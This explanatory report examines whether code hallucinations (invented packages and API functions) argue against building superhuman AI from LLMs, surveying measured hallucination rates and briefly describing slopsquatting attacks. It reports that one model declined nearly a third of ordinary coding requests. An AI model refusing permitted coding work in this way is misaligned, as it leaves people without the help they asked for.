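# Can superhuman AI be built from large language models that invent code libraries and functions?

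## What is the argument from invented code, and what do its terms mean?

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Programmers use them to write code, some of which refers to software that does not exist. Some people take this as evidence that nobody will build superhuman AI from such models, at least not by making them larger.

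Here is a made-up case. A programmer asks a model for a script that removes duplicate rows from a spreadsheet, and the model returns this:

```python
import sheet_deduper

table = sheet_deduper.load("sales.xlsx")
table.drop_repeats()
table.save("sales_clean.xlsx")
```

It reads well. Suppose, though, that nobody has ever published anything called `sheet_deduper`. Python stops at the first line with a `ModuleNotFoundError` and never opens the spreadsheet. The programmer may assume that the software is merely missing from this computer and try to install it, in which case the installer searches a public catalogue for the name, finds nothing and gives up. (If a stranger has registered the name in the meantime, the installer fetches the stranger's code. Attackers who do this on purpose are "slopsquatting".)

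The script tries to import a package, also called a library, which is a published bundle of reusable code that a programmer installs by name. Packages are listed in a public catalogue called a registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A library's API is the set of functions, methods and parameters it offers to other programs. A model produces a package hallucination when it names a package that is not in the relevant registry, and an API hallucination when it uses a function, method or parameter that the real library does not have.

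Checking the registry is the way to tell whether a package exists, because Python raises the same `ModuleNotFoundError` for an invented package and for a real one that isn't installed. A package's import name can also differ from its registry name. For example, code that imports `sklearn` needs the package `scikit-learn`.

To see how a name like `sheet_deduper` can come out at all, it helps to know how an LLM writes. The software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the request and everything written so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, often with some randomness, appends it and runs the network again. For a request *x* and an answer *y* of *n* tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

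P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

After `import`, the fragments `sheet`, `_` and `deduper` may each be a likely continuation of the one before. No factor in the product refers to PyPI, and no step in the loop does either unless somebody adds a lookup. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a high value of P(y | x) reflects the model's certainty given the text it learned from and does not imply that the answer is correct.

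### Bugs and hallucinations

Invented names need a different kind of repair from the bugs that human programmers write all the time. Suppose a perfect debugger, someone who can repair any fault in a program, is working on the script. If the script skips the first row because a loop starts counting at 1 instead of 0, the debugger can fix that bug by changing the number, and everything the code refers to stays the same. The debugger can't fix `sheet_deduper` this way because the package doesn't exist, so they have to use another package or write the missing one.

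Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, use nearly the same test. For them a hallucination is "code that would work if imagined functions or arguments existed". They also match the kinds of invention to the errors that Python raises, roughly as follows (the examples are illustrations, with `np` as the usual short name for the numerical library NumPy):

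| What the model invents | Example | Python's error |
|---|---|---|
| A package | `import sheet_deduper` | `ModuleNotFoundError` |
| Something to import from a real package | `from numpy import linear_regression` | `ImportError` |
| A function or method of a real library | `np.linear_regression(X, y)` | `AttributeError` |
| A parameter of a real function | `np.mean(x, ignore_missing=True)` | `TypeError` |

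The last row is less clear-cut, because Python also raises a `TypeError` when code passes the wrong type of data to a real function. Miranda-Pena and colleagues count some of those cases as hallucinations too, but the perfect debugger would classify many of them as bugs.

Other definitions are even looser. Gao and colleagues begin with a similar contrast: `pritn("Hello")` is a mistake, while a call to `calculateSquareRoot()` is a hallucination if the library has no such function. (`pritn` doesn't exist either, but it is clearly a misspelling of `print`.) They add that hallucinations often come with high confidence, which can't be determined from the code alone. Their full classification also includes writing a different sorting algorithm from the one the user asked for, and calling `torch.compile()` under a version of the PyTorch library older than 2.0. That function was added in 2.0, so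 whether an API "exists" depends on the version.

Anyone comparing published rates therefore has to check which definition each one uses. The narrow definition is relevant to the argument about superhuman systems because that argument starts from libraries and functions that don't exist. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison makes the same distinction in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (2025), treating invented methods and libraries as a separate issue from bugs.

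### The argument in four premises

According to Willison, developers often report that their confidence in LLMs as coding tools collapsed when they encountered an invented method. In the argument here, the invented names are evidence for a much stronger claim, that there is a limit to what anyone can build from the technology.

People have reached that conclusion for several reasons. In December 2023 Willison (2023) quoted the AI researcher Jeremy Howard as saying that "the current LLMs are not a path to ASI", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Howard's complaint was mainly about planning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives hallucination more weight. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports his complaints that LLMs hallucinate even when users tell them not to, and that they lack world models, meaning internal representations of how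 things are and how they behave. His criticism is of LLMs in particular, and he allows that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he expects to need something else, could deliver what LLMs have not.

Written out as premises, the argument from invented code runs:

- P1: Current LLMs invent the names of packages and functions.
- P2: This shows that they lack something, such as reliable knowledge of what exists or awareness of where their knowledge ends.
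- P3: Superhuman capability requires that thing.
- P4: Nothing that anyone does to an LLM will supply it.
- Conclusion: Nobody can build a superhuman system from current LLMs.

The conclusion follows only if "that thing" means the same thing throughout the argument, and its meaning can easily shift. If it means a complete memory of every function in every library, P2 is obviously true, but P3 looks weak, since expert programmers look things up rather than memorize all of that. If it means awareness of one's own limits, P3 becomes much more plausible, and P2 becomes the premise that needs support.

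P1 can be tested by counting how often models name packages that no registry contains and how often they invent functions inside real libraries. As worded, it needs only a few cases to be true. The rest of the argument requires the inventions to be frequent or persistent enough to reveal something about the models in general.

P2 depends on why a model invents a name instead of saying that it does not know. The model may have no usable sign that it is guessing. Or it may have one but guess anyway because its training rewards guessing, in which case the inventions are evidence about the training and P2 is much weaker. Marcus goes further in *Humans versus Machines*. He writes that an LLM produces everything, true or false, by the same process of reconstructing likely words, and that the process that lets it generalise also creates hallucinations. On his account, a model that invents a package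 is working as usual, and we notice only because the name is false. He thinks some errors would remain even with perfect data, so his view also supports P4.

Besides knowledge of names and awareness of limits, the missing thing could be a world model or planning, both mentioned earlier. Each candidate that critics propose gives a different version of P2 and P3, and each version needs its own defence.

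### What counts as superhuman

Judging P3 requires a definition of superhuman capability. The usual starting point is "Levels of AGI", a scheme that Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *Position* (2023). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) still builds on it. The scheme rates systems on performance and generality. Performance levels rise from "Emerging" through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to "Superhuman", which means outperforming 100% of humans. Generality is either narrow, covering a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, or general, covering a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills.

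Narrow superhuman systems already exist. Morris and colleagues list Stockfish, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. A general system at the same level would be an artificial superintelligence.

Some definitions are stricter. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) defines a superintelligence as vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe an ASI that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and does so perhaps ten times faster or more. They concede that a system that only reaches expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a lesser form of superintelligence. The stricter the definition, the easier it is to maintain that LLMs will never meet it. A sensible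 middle course is to call a system superhuman when it performs above the best human experts, either in one field (narrowly superhuman) or across nearly all intellectual work (generally superhuman).

P3 has some credible support as a claim about general capability. Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask for help, which they take to include awareness of one's own limits, among the key prerequisites of generality. They also hold that a model which can write code but is not reliably correct does not yet perform well enough for its generality to count. But they want a system to know when to ask because this supports alignment (keeping the system's behaviour in line with what people intend) and suitable interaction with people. This does not show that a system without such awareness must perform worse than experts. They also expect the pass mark for a general system to be very high but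 probably below 100%, since individual humans' abilities are uneven too.

Marcus's definition of AGI, which Morris and colleagues quote, requires reliability comparable to or beyond that of human intelligence. One test he has proposed is writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines. If superhuman capability includes human-level reliability by definition, and reliability depends on the missing thing, then P3 is nearly true by definition. This leaves open how many errors, and of what kind, a system can make and still qualify.

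P3 is much less plausible for narrow capability. Stockfish doesn't need to recognize the limits of its knowledge of other subjects to be superhuman at chess. Programming is an intermediate case, because an invented function is a mistake in the very field where the system is supposed to excel. How much the mistake matters depends on whether it gets corrected. A programmer who misremembers a function, sees the error and fixes it may still be better than all their colleagues. So the practical test of P3, for both narrow and general capability, is whether occasional inventions stop these systems from finishing long or very hard work.

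### Three meanings of "built from current LLMs"

P4 is the most ambitious of the four premises because it covers everything that anyone might do to an LLM. How hard it is to defend depends on what "built from" means.

It can mean using broadly the same method with more parameters, data and computing power. Marcus (2025) criticises this approach in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, arguing that pure scaling has failed to produce AGI. On this reading, P4 claims only that greater size will not supply what is missing. The relevant questions are whether larger models invent fewer names and whether more computing power and data would be enough by themselves.

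But the recipe changes over time. Genewein and colleagues describe the current one as prediction training on large bodies of human text, then several stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with longer reasoning, document retrieval and tools added when the model is in use. They report that the later training stages have recently begun to use as much computing power as the first, or more. "Merely" scaling up in 2026 therefore means scaling several things that once counted as additions to the recipe, so a claim that scaling has failed is clear only if it is dated.

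"Built from" can also mean using the same models with further training, tools and checks. The training can include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check and receives a reward when it succeeds. The model can also run as an agent, in a loop with tools, so that it can execute its code, read the error and try again. A checker that looked up every package in the registry would reject `sheet_deduper` before anyone ran the script.

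Checking package names with an outside tool leaves the network unchanged, so it doesn't supply the missing awareness if that awareness has to sit inside the network. If capability belongs to the whole system, the check closes the gap, at least for package names. Morris and colleagues favour judging systems by what they can accomplish, whatever the mechanism, which supports judging the whole system. That also seems the fairer comparison, since human experts work with manuals and compilers at hand. On this view, measuring how many inventions outside tools can catch directly tests P4.

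In the loosest sense, LLMs do the research that leads to a different kind of successor. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that superintelligence will arrive through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research, and Genewein and colleagues treat such recursive improvement as one of four routes from AGI to ASI. In this sense, P4 could be true and the conclusion still false, because the successor might not be an LLM and might not inherit the defect. To rule out this route, a critic has to add the premise that models which invent names cannot contribute enough to the research to find such a successor. That premise is about LLMs' ability to do research and needs separate evidence.

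Superhuman AI might also come from an approach other than LLMs, a possibility outside all three meanings. According to *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it is unclear whether LLMs can get that far, but other approaches may do so soon even if LLMs do not. If human researchers found such an approach without help from LLMs, superhuman AI would arrive even if the argument from invented code were sound.

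## How often do language models name packages that do not exist?

Packages are a good place to start counting inventions, because a registry gives a fairly clear answer on whether a name exists.

Published studies use two different rates, which are easy to confuse:

- mention-level rate = invented package names ÷ all package names in the answers
- generation-level rate = answers with at least one invented name ÷ all answers

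If a model answers 100 requests and names two packages in each answer, it gives 200 names. If ten of those names don't exist and each falls in a different answer, the mention-level rate is 5% and the generation-level rate is 10%. If instead 80 of the answers need no outside package and the other 20 name ten each, the total is still 200 names. But if the ten invented names all fall in two answers, the mention-level rate is still 5% while the generation-level rate is 2%. Converting one rate into the other therefore requires knowing how the names are spread over the answers.

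### The baseline: 16 models from 2023 and 2024

Later work usually starts from *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024). The study tested three commercial OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo) and 13 open models, which anyone can download and run.

Half of the requests were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. For the other half, the team had another model, Llama-2 70B, write a coding request from the description of each of the most downloaded packages on PyPI and npm. Fourteen models each answered 19,200 requests in Python and as many in JavaScript, and two answered only the Python ones, for a total of 576,000 code samples.

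Finding the package names in those samples was harder than it sounds, since the name in an `import` line can differ from the name in the registry. The researchers collected names in three ways:

- They picked out any install commands in the answer, which appeared in only 7% of the output.
- They gave the finished code back to the model that wrote it and asked which packages the code needed.
- They showed the model the original request again and asked which packages would be useful.

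They then compared every name with lists of all the packages on PyPI and npm as of 10 January 2024.

So most of the names came from follow-up questions, not the code itself. Asking those questions is sensible, because a programmer who gets a missing-package error may well ask the model what to install. But the third question told the model to begin its reply with the name of a package. Even a model that would have used only Python's built-in modules had to name something, and the instruction did not allow "I don't know" as an answer. The rates therefore reflect some pressure to produce a name.

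The models produced about 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. These included 205,474 different invented names. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, at 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript, and CodeLlama 7B had the highest, at 26.12% and 35.71%.

All of these rates are percentages of package mentions. The 19.7% figure does not mean that a fifth of the code samples contained an invented package, and the study does not report how many did. A blog post by the security company Socket confuses the two measures when it says that CodeLlama 7B and CodeLlama 34B hallucinated "in over a third of outputs". More than a third of the packages the two models named were invented, but only in JavaScript.

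Spracklen and colleagues call their rates a lower bound, which is too strong, because the rates could be too high as well as too low. They could be too low because somebody may already have registered an invented name before the lists were made, in which case it counted as real. They could be too high because Python's standard library modules, such as `os`, `math` and `json`, come with the language and so need no entry on PyPI. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that counting such modules as inventions raised the Python rate of eight small models from 24.7% to 32.3% under ordinary settings, and by up to 9.4 percentage points under others. They see this as a general flaw in earlier evaluations, and it could well have inflated the 2024 Python figures.

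A registry check also doesn't show whether a real package is the right one. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends `tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files. That package exists, but it formats text tables and has nothing to do with PDFs. The programmer wanted `tabula-py`. Under the narrow definition, this is an ordinary mistake rather than a hallucination, and no rate in this section includes it.

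### Are the inventions random slips?

An LLM usually picks each token with some randomness, so an invented package name might be due to chance alone. If so, we could learn little from it about what the model lacks. Spracklen and colleagues tested this possibility in several ways, only in Python and mostly with two OpenAI models and two open ones.

Every model invented packages more often at higher temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each choice a model makes. For the OpenAI models, the rate rose slightly between 0 and 1, the range most people use, and steeply between 1 and the maximum of 2, where it reached 8.9% for GPT-4 and 31.8% for GPT-3.5. The open models allowed settings up to 5, and at the top of that range they named more invented packages than real ones.

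Reducing the randomness did not eliminate the problem, however. The main test produced the 5.2% and 21.7% rates even though its follow-up questions ran at a temperature of 0.01, which is close to always choosing the likeliest token. The team also tried excluding unlikely tokens. This should have lowered the rate if invented names came from rare tokens, but the rate rose by 1.16% on average.

Next they took 500 requests that had already led to an invented name and ran each of them ten more times. The results split into two groups:

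| How often the same invented name came back in ten runs | Share of names |
|---|---|
| Every time | 43% |
| More than once (including every time) | 58% |
| Never | 39% |

Only about 3% of the invented names came back exactly once. A name that returns ten times out of ten is hardly a random error. Still, the paper lists a temperature of 0.01 for its main test and gives no separate setting for the repeats. If the repeats also used 0.01, the low temperature would partly explain the near-identical answers, and the 43% would overstate how often a programmer using ordinary settings would see the same name again.

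Misspelling doesn't explain much either. The researchers measured how many single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions it takes to turn each invented Python name into the nearest real one (the Levenshtein distance). For example, `reqests` is one edit from `requests`. Of 76,489 different invented names, 13.4% were one or two edits from a real name, 37.9% were three to five, and 48.6% were six or more.

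They conclude that most inventions are substantively different from existing names. That is right about spelling, but the number of edits is a poor guide to meaning. Adding `-utils` to the end of a real name takes six edits, yet a programmer would see the connection at once. So the 48.6% may include many names that a model built from familiar parts, just as `sheet_deduper` combines two ordinary words.

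About 8.7% of the invented Python names belonged to real JavaScript packages, which suggests that the models sometimes confused the two languages. Only 0.17% belonged to packages that had once been on PyPI and had since disappeared, although the researchers had expected many.

This evidence gives some support to the argument from invented code. Many of the invented names recur when the same model is run again, so they are not just noise. But they would also recur if the model had simply learned a wrong name, and a wrong fact is a much smaller defect than having no grasp of what exists.

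### The same requests in 2026

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same requests to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. Two of the models are from Anthropic, and one each from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

The fourth version of the study, dated November 2026, replaces all the numbers in the first three. Those versions gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10%, which some people may still be citing. They used package lists from 2025, so they wrongly counted packages that appeared between then and the test as invented. They also counted correct import names as invented packages, the same problem as with `sklearn`.

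For the new version, Churilov looked up each candidate name in the live registries, using two methods per registry and two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He counted a name as absent only if every check agreed. If the package existed, he compared its creation date with the date of the model's answer. A name registered after the answer still counted as invented, which applied to about 1% of invented names within six months. He also removed import names that belong to known packages, unless a model had told the user to install the package under that name.

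These corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, went from 1,394 invented mentions to 1,098, and 189 of the 296 that disappeared were import names of real packages. Here are the corrected results, in percent:

| Model | Invented names (mention level) | Answers with an invented name (generation level) | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 2.34 | 1.27 |
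| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 2.75 | 18.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 3.39 | 8.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 2.66 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 2.15 | 31.51 |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks last by the mention-level rate but first by the generation-level rate, mainly because it refused almost a third of the requests. A refusal contains no package names, so it doesn't affect the mention-level rate, but it counts as an answer without an invented name, which lowers the generation-level rate. Excluding refusals, about 3.1% of GPT-5.4-mini's answers contain an invented name, compared with 2.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.4-mini drops from first place to third.

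How often an answer includes a nonexistent package also depends on how many packages the model names. Churilov's counts imply that, excluding refusals, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named roughly 1.1 packages per answer and DeepSeek V3.2 about 0.7. Sonnet therefore has more chances per answer to name a package that doesn't exist, even though a smaller share of its names are false.

Churilov counts an answer as a refusal if the model declined or returned no usable code, a definition that includes the reply "none". Spracklen and colleagues had told their models to reply "None" when a question needed no code, so some of the 2026 refusals may be good answers. These refusals therefore don't reliably show that a model recognized it didn't know a package.

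### Has anything improved since 2024?

Churilov's own reading is that the newer models sit at the level of the best commercial models of 2024, and that open models have caught up. DeepSeek V3.2 is an open model and its 4.80% is far below the 13.63% that was the lowest open-model rate in the earlier study. (It is also about 20 times the size of the largest CodeLlama in that study, going by the 671 billion parameters that *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gives for it.)

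Commercial models seem to have made very little progress in two years, but two differences between the studies limit the comparison. First, GPT-4 Turbo was one of OpenAI's strongest models in its day, whereas GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the small, cheap members of their families. Second, the studies collected package names differently. Spracklen and colleagues asked models for packages that "would be useful" and ended up with almost four names per code sample. Churilov took names only from the code and the install commands, and the resulting counts imply about 0.7 per answer. Asking for a list of useful packages invites more guessing than asking for a working script, so the older method probably gives higher rates of invented names for the same model. If so, the 2026 models would look worse if they were tested the 2024 way.

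In 2024 the models invented package names more often in JavaScript than in Python. In 2026 all five do the opposite, with rates of 4.38% to 5.95% in Python and 1.67% to 2.93% in JavaScript. The change in method may also explain this reversal. Churilov suggests that npm's naming is more uniform, whereas Python packages mix underscores, dashes and dots and often have an import name that differs from the registry name. This gives a model more ways to build a plausible but wrong name.

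That may be part of it, but it does not explain why the order changed, because Python names were just as varied in 2024. Other studies give a hint. Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, tested models of 2024 and, like Churilov, read the names from the code. They too found Python worse. Djire and colleagues asked small models for lists of packages, much as the 2024 baseline did, and found JavaScript slightly worse:

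| Study | Where the names come from | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | Mostly follow-up questions | 15.8% of names | 21.3% of names |
| Djire and colleagues | A request for a list | 22.2% of names | 23.4% of names |
| Krishna and colleagues | The code | 23.1% of answers | 14.7% of answers |
| Churilov | The code and install commands | 5.3% of names | 2.4% of names |

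The figures for Djire and colleagues and for Churilov are plain averages over their models. Which language has the higher rate follows the method at least as well as it follows the year. One possible cause is that some real Python packages are still counted as invented because their import names differ from their registry names. Churilov's list of known import names covers about 1,157 of them, and he concedes that less common mismatches still count against the models. JavaScript code hardly has this problem because it normally uses the registry name itself. But the gap remained after he removed the known mismatches, and the ones he missed would have to be numerous to account for all of it. Running one model through both methods would settle the question and take few resources.

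In 2024 nearly all the models invented packages more often on the Stack Overflow questions than on the requests written by an LLM, while in 2026 all five did so more often on the LLM-written requests. A change in method could also explain this reversal, since the older study required a package name even for the many Stack Overflow questions that need no outside package.

### Names that all five models invent

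Churilov found 104 package names that all five models had invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. They are under 5% of the 2,282 different invented names in his data, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or about 42%.

More than half of the shared names (54 of 104) are a single edit away from a registered package, but PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm has 4.2 million, so many short strings are close to a real name by chance. When Churilov allowed two edits instead of one, 81 of the 104 names matched a registered package, and he dropped that version of the test because it was so uninformative.

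Five models from four developers are still unlikely to have arrived at the same false name by coincidence. Churilov proposes two explanations. The models may have learned the name from tutorials and forum posts that refer to a package by its module name or an informal name, since every developer trains on much the same public text. Or the models may extend a naming convention too far. For example, Ember, a JavaScript framework, has modules with names like `@ember/service`, which programmers import in their code but can't install separately because they come inside Ember's main package. A model trained on thousands of such imports may treat the name as a package to install.

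A human programmer could make both mistakes from the same evidence. To the extent that these mistakes explain the shared names, the names are evidence of confusing text and conventions more than of a missing ability. This explanation is untested, though, because nobody outside the companies can search the training data.

Models mostly invent different names. For an average pair of models, only 22% of the names that either invented were invented by both. In the 2024 study, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one model. One of Churilov's examples looks like improvisation. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code that loads `@opentelemetry/auto`, which does not exist, and on the next line loads `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`, which does.

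### What the 2026 numbers leave out

Churilov's requests have been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates too low. The models had no tools, whereas coding assistants today can often search a package registry or run their own code. The two Anthropic models ran without extended thinking (a mode in which the model writes out long reasoning before it answers), and GPT-5.4-mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting to save money. Churilov did not test whether more reasoning would change the results. He isn't certain which DeepSeek model he tested, because some responses were labeled as a different version.

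The largest gap in the evidence is for the strongest models. Churilov calls his five models "frontier", but nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for the strongest models of late 2026, unless a developer has put one in a system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model. Other recent work used smaller models. Djire and colleagues tested models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, partly so that everything would fit on a single graphics processor, and found that 16% to 48% of the package names did not exist. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B, with a 70-billion-parameter model as a fallback. These results are useful to people who run small models on their own machines, but they can't support a claim about the limits of the technology.

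### Can coding scores fill the gap?

If models that write better code also invent fewer packages, one could estimate the missing rates from published coding scores. Krishna and colleagues looked for this link by giving 11 models from 2024 91 requests in each of three languages (Python, JavaScript and Rust). They made each request five times, which gave 455 answers per model and language.

Their rate is a generation-level one, so it is not comparable with the 2024 baseline. It ran from 0.22% to 46.15%. The lowest figure is a single answer out of 455, by Nemotron-Llama-3.1 in both JavaScript and Rust, and the highest is Granite-3.0 in Python. The requests were also harder than everyday ones. Some of them asked for five libraries at once, and some of the tasks involved obscure software, such as connecting to a particular piece of 1970s hardware. A few of the requests planted a false name, which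 roughly doubled the rate. (In *Refusing the Impossible*, one planted npm name fooled 16 of 17 models.)

Ten of the 11 models had scores on HumanEval and MBPP, two standard tests of short programming problems. The rate of inventing packages had a strong correlation with the HumanEval score (−0.79) but a weak one with the MBPP score (−0.29), and with ten models a correlation as small as the second could easily be chance. Krishna and colleagues conclude that high coding scores in general suggest a low tendency to invent packages. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because the two tests measure much the same skill and a reliable link should produce similar correlations with both.

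The link also does not seem to have held over time. LLMs became much better at programming between 2024 and 2026, yet Churilov's rates are close to GPT-4 Turbo's. That comparison is loose because the methods and choice of models differed, but there is still no good basis for extrapolating from the 2024 scores to a rate for today's best models.

*Importing Phantoms* tested Llama-3.1-70B and two models derived from it, all with 70 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-70B invented a package in 22.78% of its answers, averaged over the three languages. Dracarys, which another company had trained further for programming, did so in 12.75%, and NVIDIA's Nemotron in 1.76%. Part of Nemotron's low rate may come from naming fewer packages, which the study did not measure. Even so, the thirteenfold difference between Llama and Nemotron makes it unlikely that the rate is a fixed property of the underlying network.

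## How often do they invent functions inside libraries that do exist?

A model can pick a real package and still call something the package does not contain. These API hallucinations come in four main kinds. In the examples, `pd` is the data-analysis library pandas, `df` is a pandas table, and `tf` is the machine-learning library TensorFlow.

| Kind | Example | What is wrong | When Python raises an error |
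|---|---|---|---|
| Invented function | `df.remove_nulls()` | pandas has no such method (the real one is `dropna`) | When the line runs |
| Real method on the wrong object | `df["price"].to_numpy().fillna(0)` | `fillna` works on a pandas column, but `to_numpy()` has turned the column into a NumPy array | When the line runs |
| Invented parameter | `pd.DataFrame(df, suffixes=("_d", "_z"))` | `suffixes` belongs to another function, `merge` | When the line runs, or never if the function accepts any parameter |
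| Removed function | `tf.Session()` | TensorFlow dropped it in version 2 | When the line runs, but only under version 2 |

None of these four lines fails at import, because Python doesn't look up a method until it reaches the line that calls it. If that line handles a rare case, such as a corrupted file, the program may run for months before it fails. An invented or removed function fails at import only if the code imports it by name. For example, `from sklearn.externals import joblib` worked in old versions of the library scikit-learn but now stops the program at that line, which is usually near the top of the file. Compilers for languages such as Go and Rust check names before the program runs, so they reject a program that contains even one invented function.

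Some invented parameters never raise an error. Some Python functions accept any named argument and ignore the ones they don't use, so a call such as `save(table, "out.csv", compress=True)` can write an uncompressed file with no warning. *DELULU* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) includes only inventions that provably raise an error. Just 22 of its 374 Python examples have an invented parameter, because so many Python functions accept whatever the caller passes.

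Models often call a real method on the wrong object when they have to connect several parts of a library. In *Hallucination Inspector*, Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026) gave two open models 51 pieces of Android code that each used an outdated function, told them which function had replaced it, and asked for a rewrite. One answer called `setStreamType` on an `AudioAttributes.Builder`, which has no such method, and the researchers trace the method to an older Android class. Qwen2.5 32B invented at least one name in 26 of the 51 rewrites, and Codestral 22B did so in 21.

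Most of those inventions were methods that the object doesn't have (28 for Qwen2.5, against 15 other inventions, such as constants and imports). The 28 include methods that don't exist anywhere, so they don't show how often the model used a real method on the wrong object. The researchers also favoured cases where the new function needs new types of object, so the figure of one half doesn't represent everyday use.

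### Why functions are harder to count than packages

A researcher can check a package name by looking it up in one registry. No registry lists the functions of every library, so researchers have to compile a list for each one. Tileria and colleagues could do this for Android because its developer kit includes a full machine-readable specification. Even a complete list doesn't settle every case, because whether `x.fillna(0)` is correct depends on what `x` holds when the line runs.

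The list also has to match the library version, as with `tf.Session()`. Earlier versions of the plotting library Matplotlib accepted `plt.stem(x, y, use_line_collection=True)`, but Miranda-Pena and colleagues give `use_line_collection` as an example of an imaginary parameter. A model that writes it has probably learned from old code. This is weaker support for P2 than a name that never existed, because a human expert returning after a few years away would make the same mistake.

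The third difficulty is that Python, Ruby, PHP and Julia resolve many names only at run time. To catch an invented method by running the code, researchers need the right libraries, suitable input and a test that reaches the line. The program then usually stops at the first error, which hides any later ones. Erfanian and colleagues could use only about 5% of the source files they collected, because most of the others depended on other files from the same project.

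### Rare functions in cloud libraries

*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic measurement. It introduces CloudAPIBench, which contains 622 short Python tasks that use Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Each task includes the imports, the variables and a comment describing what should happen, but stops just before the API call, which the model has to write.

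The researchers compared each call with a dummy function that has the same parameters as the real one. A call was valid if it fitted. They also counted how often each function appears in The Stack v2, a very large public collection of code. Functions with more than 100 appearances counted as common, those with 11 to 100 as medium, and those with ten or fewer as rare. Here are the percentages of valid calls for three of the 12 models (the published percentages imply the group sizes in brackets):

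| Model | Common (205 tasks) | Medium (150 tasks) | Rare (267 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 84.4 | 37.3 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.2 | 70.0 | 34.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.7 | 78.7 | 38.6 |

GPT-4o solved 90.2% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of general programming, but failed on most of the rare functions.

GPT-4o's 61.4% of invalid calls includes some that left out a required argument or used the wrong real function. A later experiment gives an upper limit of 50.6% for invented functions. In that experiment, the software looked up documentation only if the function in GPT-4o's first attempt was missing from an index of real ones, or if the model had given some part of the name a probability below 0.8. This happened for 135 of the 267 rare functions. Since GPT-4o made 164 invalid calls in that group, at least 29 of them must have named a function that exists.

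Rare functions also appear far more often in the benchmark than in ordinary code, so GPT-4o's overall rate of 66.4% valid calls is a poor guide to how often a programmer would see an invalid one.

#### What documentation changed

Jain and colleagues then put documentation above the task. With StarCoder2-3B, the smallest model in its family, they made sure that the page was always the right one:

| What the model received | Valid calls, all 622 tasks (%) |
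|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.8 |
| The function's name | 52.7 |
| The name and the list of its arguments | 86.8 |
| The full documentation | 88.8 |

Most of the gain came from the arguments, so the model had at least as much trouble with parameters as with names. The list of arguments averaged about 53 tokens. If such a short note gets a small model to 87%, the model mostly lacked the facts themselves. This fits the mildest version of P2, in which models lack a complete memory of every library.

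Real search tools sometimes return the wrong page, so the researchers supplied the right page only half the time. Compared with its unaided results, GPT-4o improved from 38.6% to 47.9% on rare functions but fell from 93.7% to 54.6% on common ones. This is a worse problem than missing facts, because an irrelevant page could override knowledge the model already had. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it told the model to use the information as reference. When the software looked things up only under the two conditions above, GPT-4o reached 94.1% on common functions and 55.4% on rare ones.

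### Python tasks with popular libraries

The April 2026 study by Miranda-Pena and colleagues is closer to everyday programming. It uses three collections of Python tasks that need libraries: DS-1000 has 1,000 data-science problems, ODEX has questions that cover 79 libraries, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that cover 139 libraries. The table shows the percentage of all answers that failed with one of the four Python errors listed at the start of this report, which include `ModuleNotFoundError` and `TypeError`.

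| Model | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 2B | 10.4 | 5.4 | 22.2 |
| Granite 3B | 10.4 | 8.9 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.7 | 6.0 | 7.6 |

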